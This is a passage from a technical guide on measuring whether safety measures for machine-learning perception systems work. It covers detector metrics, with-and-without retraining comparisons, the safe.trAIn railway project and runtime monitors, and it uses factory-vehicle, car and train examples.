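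The gap also affects methods that use such diagrams to calculate confidence in the goal from confidence in each piece of evidence. If an assessor were 100% confident in E1 and E2, such a method could give 100% for the goal, although the goal does not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the combined figure is at best an upper bound.

The repaired proof is valid but not sound, because E1 is far too strong. Networks usually perform better on the pictures they learned from than on new ones, so the worst box in training is a poor guide to the worst box on the road. Taken literally, E1 also implies that every picture in the operating domain is in the training data, because that is true of every training picture. Cheng and colleagues call the condition extremely strong, say they chose it for ease of understanding, and leave a measurable replacement to future work.

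The team could still use a weaker premise, that the next encounter comes from the same conditions as 999 fresh encounters. If the team takes the largest width ratio from those 999, the chance that the next encounter requires a larger one is at most 1 in 1,000. The same holds for height, so the chance that the enlarged box is too small in either direction is at most 2 in 1,000. That bound is above the factory's target of 0.75 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters, so the team would need more data, but it could at least test the premise.

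Enlargement also cannot help when the network draws no box for a person. E2 obscures this limit because it can only be true if every labelled person in the training data has a box to enlarge. An effectiveness claim for the measure should therefore name the failure it addresses as badly placed boxes, not missed pedestrians in general.

Enlarging the boxes reduces availability, which Cheng and colleagues do not measure. Every box grows to 2.28 times its area, including boxes that were already correct. In the factory, a person 0.6 metres wide who stands 0.2 metres clear of the vehicle's path would get a box 1.14 metres wide. The box extends 0.27 metres beyond the person on each side, so the vehicle stops for somebody it could have passed. Because the ratio is a maximum over the training pictures, one bad picture can set it for every box, and adding data can raise it but never lower it. A box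 the size of the whole image would always achieve full containment, so a team that uses this metric also has to count needless stops.

### Weighting errors by distance, speed and path

Containment deals with badly placed boxes. To distinguish dangerous misses from harmless ones, engineers can weight each error by the hazard it creates.

The standard score for a detector is average precision, which combines recall and precision (the share of reported objects that really exist) over a range of confidence thresholds. The simplest way to weight objects in this score is by distance. Dividing each object's weight by its distance from the vehicle makes nearby misses count more.

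Speed matters too, and Kaul and colleagues combine it with distance by calculating how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance R that the car is approaching at a constant closing speed v, with a reaction time t, the required deceleration is:

a = v² / (2 (R − v·t))

A car travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 1.8 m/s² to stop before reaching a stationary person 60 metres ahead, which Kaul and colleagues class as safe. At 20 metres, it must brake at 6.2 m/s², which falls in their most severe class. A failure to detect the person therefore becomes more serious the longer it lasts as the car approaches. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) also includes detection time, on the grounds that a system must know about dangerous objects in time to avoid them.

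For false detections, Kaul and colleagues instead add up the speed the car would lose, which is closer to measuring a loss of availability. It is useful to keep the two measures separate. When they tested three detection systems on recorded drives from the public nuScenes dataset, at a single confidence threshold, the system with the fewest false detections of cars had the highest total braking demand from missed cars.

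Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of all errors across two datasets fell below their thresholds for a critical error, so a raw error count greatly overstates the danger. Their weighted count also overstates it, because the filter that selects possible collisions does not account for lanes. With this filter, roughly 90% of the missed cars they rated as critical on nuScenes were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. They recommend the scores for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying safety.

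The planner can help identify which missed objects matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at one location after another and check whether the planner's action would change. If the car is driving straight ahead, adding an object in its lane would change the action, but adding one far to the side would not. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, no additional object would change the action. They use the result to decide which parts of an image need high resolution, but the same check can also be applied to objects that a detector missed.

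This kind of weighting inherits the planner's faults. If the planner wrongly ignores people at the kerb, failing to detect one doesn't change its action, so the miss looks harmless. The choice of reference also matters, because the comparison can't reveal errors that the reference shares. Pham Cong and colleagues reproduced the action based on full high-resolution detection in about 98% of frames, but if the high-resolution detector also misses a person, the two actions agree and are both wrong.

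### Whether weighted metrics predict collisions

A weighted metric still has to pass the test, even though it sounds more relevant to safety. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, asked people to judge scenes in which their planner-based metric disagreed with standard ones. People sided with the planner-based metric 79% of the time, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about collisions.

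Two simulation studies compared metrics with collisions directly. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated car and drove it through dense city traffic. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, ran 12 detectors 100 times each in a simulated car park where a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. The metric in *USC* extends containment to three dimensions by requiring the predicted box to enclose the object as viewed from the car and to be no farther away than the object. This is averaged with the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with the detector's accuracy in estimating position, size, direction and speed.

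| Metric | Correlation, city traffic (16 detectors) | Correlation, car park (12 detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by distance | 0.955 | – |
| Containment combined with nuScenes score | – | 0.925 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.770 | – |

The safety-weighted metrics did best in both studies, but their lead is uncertain. With only 12 detectors, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.925 runs from about 0.75 to 0.98, and for 0.806 from about 0.43 to 0.94. Ten of the 12 were retrained versions of one network, so they are not fully independent. Distance weighting improved predictions of collisions in city traffic but worsened predictions of overall driving performance, because it favoured cautious cars that completed less of the route.

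The planner-based metric did worst in city traffic. One likely reason is that the planned path shifts just as much when an error makes the car brake for nothing as when it makes the car fail to brake for a person. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that another planner might have given a different result.

More recent work gives stronger evidence because it changes a detector and measures the effect on collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrained a driving model with a version of IoU that gives more weight to the side of an object nearest the car. The share of planned paths that collided with something in the nuScenes recordings fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The weighted IoU rose from 42.5% to 43.3%, while ordinary IoU fell from 44.0% to 43.5% and the nuScenes score from 52.4% to 51.5%. A team that selected models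 by either standard metric would have rejected the model with fewer collisions. However, the test used recorded traffic, so other road users could not react to the car.

The same study shows how the choice of metric can change a safety measure's apparent value. Adding roadside sensors to a car's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance, raised average precision by 10.5 percentage points. When the weighted IoU was used to match boxes, the gain shrank to 0.7 points, because the roadside data tended to place objects slightly too far from the car.

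Liao and colleagues also tried to convert a detection gain into collisions prevented. For a system that also uses cameras, the weighted score rose by 7.5 points. Assuming a correlation of −0.8 and a straight-line relationship, they estimated that collisions at an intersection would fall from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. They describe these assumptions as strong. Under the same formula, the gain would eliminate all collisions at an intersection that started with 1.44 a year, and would leave an impossible −0.2 at one that started with one a year. *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) criticises this area of research for treating better average precision as a safety benefit without linking it to collision risk. It also criticises simulation studies that rely on a few hand-made scenarios in light traffic.

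A metric that correlates highly with simulated driving performance may still track the wrong outcome. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for planned paths in recorded traffic with results in a simulator where other road users react. Across eight driving systems, a combined score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the simulator's driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and only 0.45 for the collision-avoidance score.

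All eight systems avoided collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. Because they differed so little on that metric, the results don't show that collision avoidance is unimportant. An effectiveness claim about collisions needs a metric that predicts them, and the driving score combines safety with route completion. Under one of the benchmark's two scoring protocols, driving too slowly twice multiplies the score by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, a slightly heavier penalty than the 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues mainly used the other protocol, which reports slow driving separately, but that score also depends on how much of the route the car completes.

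Weighted metrics are therefore useful for choosing between detectors. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a metric, whereas testing one detector in simulation took three days. But supporting a claim that hazardous misses have fallen to 0.75 per 1,000 encounters still requires counting them.

### Confident errors

If a system can fall back on a safe action when its model's confidence is low, the most dangerous errors are those made with high confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives two metrics for this situation. The team first chooses a confidence threshold and treats every prediction at or above it as certain.

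- The remaining error rate is the share of all inputs that the model classifies wrongly with certainty.
- The remaining accuracy rate is the share of all inputs that the model classifies correctly with certainty.

A hypothetical classifier labels pictures of a factory vehicle's path "person" or "clear". The remaining inputs are uncertain, and for these the vehicle slows down or stops.

| Confidence threshold | Remaining error rate | Remaining accuracy rate | Uncertain |
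|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 88% | 11.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 60% | 39.9% |

Raising the threshold reduces confident errors but makes the vehicle slow down more often, so a team should report the two rates together. The two rates are also a practical way to judge confidence scores. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) explains that a model's estimates of its own uncertainty have no true values to be compared against, but a team can check whether the estimates make the model's predictions safer.

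The remaining error rate tracks the hazard only if the fallback works and the team counts only the dangerous errors. A confident "clear" in front of a person can cause an injury, while a confident "person" when the path is clear only wastes time. The metrics are also harder to apply to an object detector, because it produces no box, and hence no confidence score, for a person it overlooks. The section on runtime monitors covers metrics for mechanisms that judge the whole image.

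### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which applies the idea behind statement coverage to a neural network's internal units. That idea, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains, is that a test that runs more of a program's statements has a better chance of finding a fault.

There is some evidence that neuron coverage describes how thorough a test set is. *DeepXplore* ran ten random test inputs through several networks and found neuron coverage a much better guide to thoroughness than code coverage. This is unsurprising, since a network runs nearly the same code for every input and only the activity of its units differs.

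Later variants are finer-grained. Two of the variants in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) use the range of values each unit produced during training. One divides this range into sections and counts how many the tests reach, and the other checks whether the tests push units beyond it. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that measures six kinds of coverage and can help a team notice that its tests leave much of a network inactive.

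Coverage doesn't measure safety. A team can raise it by adding test images without changing the network or its failure rate. Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right. In ordinary software, running a faulty statement can expose the fault, but a network has no separate unit for "person in front of a low sun" that a test could activate and check.

The figures are also hard to compare. In the *DeepXplore* experiments, the 10,000 test images in a standard set of handwritten digits gave coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in three networks, while a test set for detecting malicious files reached 100%. A required level of 80% would have failed two of the digit networks regardless of their error rates. Cheng and colleagues find that many such criteria lack a concrete connection to dependability.

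### Which metric for which claim

| Metric | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Recall or average precision over all objects | A rough comparison of detectors | A claim about a hazard concentrated in rare conditions |
| Intersection over union | A claim that boxes match objects closely | A claim that boxes cover people |
| Full containment | A claim about badly placed boxes, for a planner that keeps no margin | A claim about people without a box, or about availability |
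| Errors weighted by distance or braking | Choice of detector and search for dangerous errors | A rate of hazardous failures |
| Change in the planner's action | A claim that an error matters to this planner | A claim about another planner, or that the action was safe |
| Remaining error and accuracy rates | A claim about confident errors and lost operation, if the fallback works | A claim about objects that receive no confidence score |
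| Neuron coverage | A search for gaps in a test set | Any claim about risk |
| Hazardous misses per encounter | A claim about risk in the conditions tested | A claim about other conditions |

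## Testing measures applied during development

By counting hazardous misses, a team can learn how often its system fails, but not which safety measure affected that rate. Finding the effect of a measure applied during development usually requires training a second model for comparison.

These measures change what the model learns from or how it learns:

- **Data cleaning** corrects or removes wrong labels and damaged pictures.
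- **Added data** are further examples of situations in which the model fails. They can be real or synthetic, meaning that a simulator or an image generator produced them.
- **Augmentation** adds altered copies of existing pictures, for example darkened, blurred or with artificial rain.
- **Robust training** makes the model's output less sensitive to small disturbances, for example by training it on pictures disturbed in whatever way misleads it most.

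Risk analyses often list such measures as treatments. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) rates a driving network's failure on objects absent from its training data as a high risk and lists augmentation as one treatment. A team can use such an entry to choose a measure to try, but needs an experiment to find out how much the measure reduces the risk.

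To test the effect of adding 5,000 pictures to the training data, a tester needs a second model, trained without them, as the baseline. Each picture slightly changed the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, so the tester can't switch the pictures off and replay the same recording, as they could with a runtime monitor. The second model will also differ from the first in ways unrelated to the pictures.

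A measure's effect also depends on which other measures are in use. Suppose a detector misses 40 people in a test with neither data cleaning nor augmentation, 32 with either one alone and 30 with both. Cleaning prevents 8 misses if the team adds it first, but only 2 if the team adds it after augmentation. For the finished detector, the claim should be that cleaning prevents 2 misses, because the baseline is the same system without cleaning, which is the detector with augmentation alone.

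### Training with and without the measure

Suppose the factory team wants to know whether 5,000 extra pictures of people half hidden behind pallets make its person detector safer. It trains one model with the pictures and one without, and keeps everything else the same, including the network's architecture, the other training data and the number of training steps. The number of steps is easy to overlook, but more data often means longer training, which can improve a model by itself. The team can also train a third model with 5,000 extra ordinary pictures, to see whether any gain comes from showing half-hidden people or just from having more data.

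Next, the team trains several detectors each way. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the pictures in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different detectors. The team tests all the detectors on the same 20,000 encounters, which it kept out of the training data. The results here are invented.

| Misses in 20,000 encounters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
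|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the pallet pictures | 40 | 36 | 44 | 38 | 42 | 40 |
| With the pallet pictures | 30 | 35 | 25 | 32 | 28 | 30 |

On average, the pictures reduce misses by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000 encounters. With only one run with the pictures and one without, the team might have compared 36 misses with 35 and decided that the pictures were useless, or compared 44 with 25 and claimed a 43% reduction. The usual 95% interval for the reduction, based on the spread between runs, is about 5 to 15 misses. It accounts for chance variation in training, but not in the selection of test encounters.

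The plant will install only one model, and its result may differ from the average. If the plant installs the model with 35 misses, the reduction from the average baseline is only 12.5%. If it picks the model with 25 misses because it did best, the measured reduction is probably too high, since some of that model's lead was luck. The team would need to test that model on new encounters to measure its reduction fairly.

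Comparing two models case by case gets more information out of the same test. These are the two models from run 1:

| | Detected with the pictures | Missed with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without the pictures** | 19,957 | 3 |
| **Missed without the pictures** | 13 | 27 |

The models disagree on 16 encounters, and only those can show which model is better. McNemar's test treats each disagreement as a coin toss, because if the models were equally good, it would be as likely to go one way as the other. The chance of 3 or fewer heads in 16 tosses is about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If the team had treated 40 and 30 as results from two separate samples, the calculated chance of a gap that large would have been more than 10%.

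The coin-toss calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. Ten recordings of the same worker walking past the same pallet are closer to one encounter than to ten. The test also compares only these two models, so the team still needs the repeated runs to conclude that pallet pictures generally help.

The team then breaks the results down by operating condition, again for the models from run 1.

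| Condition | Encounters | Misses without the pictures | Misses with the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half hidden behind pallets | 1,000 | 22 | 10 |
| At the loading gate, in glaring daylight | 400 | 8 | 11 |
| Everything else | 18,600 | 10 | 9 |

Almost all of the gain comes from the pallets, and all three new misses are at the gate. Those misses could easily be chance, since three disagreements would all go this way one time in eight, so the team should check the gate in the other runs and collect more encounters there. If the effect is real, the measure could do harm elsewhere. In a hall where 1% of encounters involve pallets and 5% happen at a gate, the same rates would raise the misses from 1.7 to 1.9 per 1,000.

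Finally, the team checks whether retraining has caused other kinds of failure. A detector trained on thousands of examples of half-hidden people may start to report people where there are only stacks of pallets, making the vehicle slow down unnecessarily. Retraining can also change the confidence scores that a monitor or a fallback relies on.

A team may not be able to afford ten training runs of a large model. It can then run the comparison on a smaller version, but it has to state and defend the assumption that the effect carries over to the large model.

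### Collisions as the outcome, and the trouble with synthetic data

The retraining experiment by Liao and colleagues, described in the previous section, has several of these features, including repeated training runs and the use of collisions as the outcome. The share of planned paths that ended in a collision fell by 30% in relative terms. An effectiveness claim based on this result would also need a breakdown by condition, because the risk could have risen for some group of road users even though it fell on average.

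Experiments like this need test data that contain the hazard, and such data are scarce for railways. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) describes a dataset with people on the track, but the train often had to stand still or travel in reverse during recording for safety reasons. Several groups use simulators, but according to *OSDaR-AR*, simulated images differ too much from reality to replace real data completely.

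A synthetic test set is particularly risky for judging synthetic training data. The model may have learned something peculiar to the simulator, such as unusually clean edges around obstacles, which would raise its score on test data from the same simulator. *SynRailObs* (Guo and Rambach, 2025) avoided this problem by testing its synthetic obstacle pictures on real track, with and without ballast and in various weather. To attribute a given reduction in misses to the synthetic pictures, a team also needs to test the same detector trained without them.

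### Ten requirements for a track detector

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to organise evidence about measures applied during development. It starts with a list of "AI safety concerns", meaning AI-specific problems that may make a system less safe. A development team breaks each concern down into goals for its own application, and each goal into verifiable requirements. If the evidence does not meet a requirement, the team applies a measure and checks again.

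Schnitzer and colleagues take their example from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. A track detector marks each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. They work through three concerns and arrive at ten requirements.

| Concern | The requirement is met if | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The labelling process follows quality guidelines | Process |
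| Labels | The annotators pass a test on the guidelines | Process |
| Labels | A person has reviewed more than x% of the labels | Process |
| Labels | Training on inaccurate labels instead of accurate ones changes performance by at most ε | Measurement |
| Labels | The team has corrected or removed every image that an automatic label check flags | Process |
| Synthetic data | Performance on real and synthetic images differs by at most ε | Measurement |
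| Synthetic data | The network's internal activity on real and synthetic images differs by at most ε | Measurement |
| Robustness | Experts accept the argument that deliberate attacks need no testing | Judgement |
| Robustness | Performance under each listed condition, such as fog or a dirty lens, reaches its threshold | Measurement |
| Robustness | Performance on cases from a search for unknown weaknesses reaches its threshold | Measurement |

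For the fourth requirement, the team compares a model trained on accurately labelled images with one trained on a copy of those images in which it has deliberately introduced label errors. It tests both models on separate images with accurate labels. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result applies to these two models, and to the model used on the train only if the training set-up is the same.

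However, the requirement is met when the difference is small. A small difference means that the detector tolerates this kind of label error, but it is also evidence that correcting such errors achieves little. A team would need to find a large difference to claim that its label cleaning is effective.

Meeting the first requirement on synthetic data doesn't show that the detector performs well, because a detector that does equally badly on real and synthetic images also meets it. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this comparison insufficient for another reason: it depends heavily on the datasets used. They therefore add the requirement on internal activity, to check whether the network processes both kinds of image similarly.

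To test robustness, the team has to create most of the difficult conditions artificially, for example by changing the brightness of real images, and then justify that the altered images resemble real ones. The requirement sets a minimum performance under each condition, which helps the team decide whether the detector is good enough. However, the team needs a second detector for comparison to find out whether augmentation or robust training produced that performance.

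The suggested performance metric is the mean IoU between the predicted and the labelled track. Like other averages, it can hide failures in small but important regions. Suppose the track covers 50,000 pixels of an image, and the stretch beyond 300 metres covers only 500 of them. A detector that misses this stretch entirely can still score 0.99, even though the system on a fast train must determine early whether an obstacle far ahead is on the train's track.

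Schnitzer and colleagues give all the thresholds as symbols, without numerical values. They say that no single value suits every application and leave the choice to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. Nobody can fail the quantitative requirements until that team sets the thresholds, and if it sets them after seeing the results, it can choose values that the results already meet. Meeting the four process requirements shows only that somebody carried out the steps.

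Schnitzer and colleagues don't claim that their metrics are sufficient to show that a concern is absent, and they warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence. Datasets being compared should contain similar proportions of weather conditions and objects, and enough images for a statistically significant result. Breaking a concern down into smaller goals can also leave out part of it. The most important limit for effectiveness claims is that the method doesn't estimate the probability that the system causes harm.

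### What safe.trAIn achieved

The project ran from 2022 to March 2025 and had a numerical target. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, derives it from the principle that the system should be "overall as good as" a driver. The system is allowed to miss about 1% of dangerous obstacles on the track, so its recall must be about 99%. It was difficult to connect the evidence to this target. One of Zeller's slides has the comment "Is this really 'evidence'? For what?" next to the machine learning metrics and thresholds.

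The project ended with a list of 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that methods exist for many of them, including inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. They could not demonstrate that the problems with synthetic data and rare "corner cases" were under control, although for synthetic data they had a theoretical argument and ways to measure the gap to real data. The project did not address the model's uncertainty.

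Assessors from Germany's technical inspection companies reviewed an example safety case. In TÜV Rheinland's report, *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, Röhrig (2025) writes that proving the effectiveness of measures is extremely laborious and that the project did not fully manage it. The assessors were not convinced by the choice of criteria and thresholds, or by the size and representativeness of the tests. They also criticised the use of heat maps that mark which parts of an image influenced the network, because interpreting them is highly subjective. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* judges the approach suitable in principle but also singles out the proof of effectiveness as needing more thorough work.

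TÜV NORD reports that the detector itself also did not reach the required range of 600 metres. Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß give a more positive account in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report of the manufacturer, Siemens Mobility. They stress that the assessors found the general approach plausible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. The accounts are compatible, since an assessor can accept a plan for collecting evidence and still find the evidence incomplete. The incomplete evidence matters more to someone writing an effectiveness claim.

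Röhrig also notes that tests, including with-and-without comparisons, sometimes reveal a dangerous failure that the developers cannot fix, often because they cannot change the training in a targeted way without unwanted side effects. The project added a section for such cases, numbered "2½", to the standard railway safety report. Railway engineers would normally expect developers to correct a known dangerous fault in ordinary software, but with a trained network, the developers may have to argue in the safety case that the fault is rare enough or that another part of the system deals with it.

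According to Röhrig, no universal package of measures exists for a given safety integrity level, so each project has to show that its own measures are effective enough. The railway software standard EN 50716 advises against machine learning for all four levels, so a team that uses machine learning also has to justify deviating from the standard.

### Designing the test before the measure

A team can avoid some of these problems by deciding how to test a measure before it implements it. An evidence workstream is a procedure for doing this. It divides the work among four roles:

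- The method developer implements the measure, says what data it needs and proposes metrics for its effect.
- The data engineer builds and manages the datasets and analyses how well they cover the operating domain.
- The test engineer specifies the effectiveness test and the data it requires.
- The safety engineer checks that the measure and the test results are valid as evidence for the assurance case.

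The team keeps a ranked catalogue of possible measures for each known insufficiency. For people half hidden behind pallets, the factory's catalogue might contain extra real pictures, synthetic pictures and augmentation that covers parts of people with grey blocks. The test engineer designs the test for the chosen measures, and the method developer and the safety engineer agree on safety-related metrics. The data engineer checks whether there are enough data for a statistically significant result. The method developer implements the measures and runs the tests only after that.

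If a measure proves effective, the team adds it to the system and includes its test results in the assurance case. If it doesn't, the team can improve it or combine it with another measure and test again, or try the next measure in the catalogue. The team can also add a component to the system's design to handle the remaining failures.

The method developer runs the test and has a stake in the result, so it matters that the metric and pass mark are recorded in advance. This makes it harder to choose a favourable metric afterwards. Even then, repeated attempts make it more likely that a useless measure will pass by luck. If each useless measure has a 5% chance of passing and the team tries five, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The team should therefore also record the failed attempts, and confirm the successful measure on data that it used in none of the attempts.

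### What process evidence can add

Process evidence is a record of how a team worked, such as its labelling guidelines, review reports and training logs. Zeller and Schnitzer rely on it for concerns that are hard to quantify, including poor design choices and untrustworthy data sources. Allsopp, McCloskey and colleagues (2020), in *Generating the Evidence Necessary to Support Machine Learning Safety Claims*, use it more systematically. They model development as a series of steps that transform data and documents, look for places where a hazardous error could enter, and propose controls on the product and the process.

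Process evidence can reveal errors that a test cannot. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of annotators who disagree about whether "track" means only the metal rails or the whole track structure. Suppose every annotator marks only the rails, in both the training and test images, but the rest of the system is designed for the whole structure. The detector learns the wrong definition and scores well, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Training more models and comparing them on these images would not reveal the mistake, but someone who reads the labelling guideline could spot it in minutes.

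A with-and-without comparison also depends on process evidence. The training logs show whether the two models had the same set-up, and the data records show whether the test encounters stayed out of the training data. If either condition fails, the comparison provides little evidence of the measure's effect.

Process evidence cannot show how large a measure's effect is. A team can label 5,000 pictures perfectly and find that they show a situation the detector already handled. An annotator who passed a test on the labeling guidelines may still mislabel pictures at the end of a long shift.

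A team can sometimes turn process evidence into a measurement with almost no extra work. A record that someone reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen labels shows only that the review took place. If the reviewer also records that 12 were wrong, the team can estimate its label error rate at 0.6%. It can then introduce label errors at that rate in a training comparison to measure how many more people the detector misses.

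## Testing monitors that act during operation

Developers usually test a runtime monitor by counting how many of the model's errors it flags. But a flag prevents an injury only if the vehicle responds to it in time.

### From a failure to a safe state

Once the factory vehicle's detector has missed a person, three things must happen. The monitor has to flag the miss, the alarm has to come early enough, and the vehicle has to slow to 0.3 metres per second before it reaches the person. The monitor's effectiveness is the product of three conditional probabilities:

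P(prevented | miss) = P(flagged | miss) × P(in time | flagged miss) × P(slows | miss flagged in time)

Here is an invented example for 1,000 misses.

| Step | Probability, given the step before | Misses still on course to be prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags the miss | 80% | 800 |
| The alarm comes in time | 85% | 680 |
| The vehicle slows down | 95% | 646 |

Without the monitor there are 2 hazardous misses per 1,000 encounters. With it, 0.71 remain, which only just meets the target of 0.75. An estimate based on the 80% detection probability alone would be 0.4.

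The team has to measure each probability on real misses that got through the previous step. Suppose oil mist smears the camera lens and makes the floor slippery. The vehicle will brake worse after a real miss than it did in a braking test on a clean floor, so a 95% figure from that test would be too high.

A monitor may have very little time to raise a useful alarm. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. The tracking software drops the stopped car after the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and five more missed frames lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, an alarm raised when the track disappears leaves half a second to prevent the crash. Monitors that run a network several times on each image to check whether its outputs agree use some of that time.

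The system also needs a safe state it can reach. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) mentions switching to another system or restricting operation. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, it is often hard to build a simpler controller that works without the learned component, so many designs hand control to a person or brake hard. An emergency stop on a motorway can itself cause a crash.

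Guerin and colleagues compared a monitor's detection score with its effect on collisions in a driving simulation where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checks the contrast of the camera image and looks for implausible detections, and any alarm stops the car. They ran the scenario 53 times with various image disturbances, such as smoke and sun flare. Scored frame by frame, the monitor flagged 76% of the detector's errors and wrongly rejected 6.5% of all frames. But without the monitor, about eight of the runs ended in a collision, and the monitor prevented only half of those. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%.

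The missed collisions are probably due to a mismatch in what was measured: the frame score counted every error equally, whereas a collision depends on the few frames just before impact. Slow brakes cannot explain them, because the simulated car stopped instantly. Availability fell because one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of a run of up to 220 frames. Even if only 1% of frames had caused a false alarm, independently of each other, 89% of full-length runs would have included at least one.

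In another of their experiments, false alarms reduced safety directly. A drone that has to land in an emergency picks a landing site from its camera image, and a monitor rejects sites that look unsafe. If the monitor rejects the only good site, the drone stops its motors and parachutes down wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the unsafe sites it rejected, but about a third when scored on where the drone came down.

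### What monitors detect

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what sets off the alarm.

| Monitor | Cause of an alarm | Example in the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-domain monitor | A condition is outside the stated limits | A light sensor shows that the hall lights are off |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor | The input is unlike the training data | The image is darker than almost every training image |
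| Error monitor | The model's internal activity or output suggests a mistake | A detected person vanishes from one frame to the next |

Operating-domain monitors mostly apply fixed rules to sensor readings, so engineers can verify them like ordinary software. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) derive measurable conditions, such as visibility in fog and rainfall per hour, from a hazard analysis for automated valet parking.

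Researchers also call error monitoring "out-of-model-scope detection", but they define the term in two ways. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines it as discarding incorrect predictions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output is known to rely on. A network might represent those features and still give a wrong answer, so an effectiveness claim that uses the term should define it.

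### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many developers test their monitors on unusual inputs, partly because these are easy to produce, for example by adding pictures of unfamiliar objects to a test set or blurring the existing pictures. But models get many unusual inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong, as in this invented test with 1,000 images.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
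| **900 ordinary images** | 855 | 45 |
| **100 unusual images** | 70 | 30 |

A perfect OOD monitor flags exactly the 100 unusual images. Its developers can report a 100% detection rate for unusual images, although the monitor catches only 30 of the model's 75 errors and rejects 70 correct outputs.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested monitors on several public datasets and found that very good results on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by those results also failed to identify the one that caught errors best. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) used 79 test sets and scored the detection of unusual inputs separately from the avoidance of wrong outputs. The monitors tested were no more accurate than one that raises alarms at random.

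*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many methods that developers present as OOD detection use a classifier's internal features or confidence. These methods detect atypical internal activity or an unconfident prediction, so they miss an unusual input that produces typical features and a confident prediction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* classes such methods as error monitors and requires testers to evaluate them against the model's errors.

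OOD monitors still have a use in an assurance case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety claims depend on the system's operating context, and OOD detection can show when that context no longer applies. In the factory, that would support the "resilience claim" about what the vehicle does when its assumptions fail, but not a claim about the share of misses that the monitor flags.

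### Scores that leave the threshold open

Most monitors calculate an alarm score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Researchers commonly use two metrics to compare monitors without choosing a threshold.

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen correct output. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

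The false alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the errors. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate when the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs.

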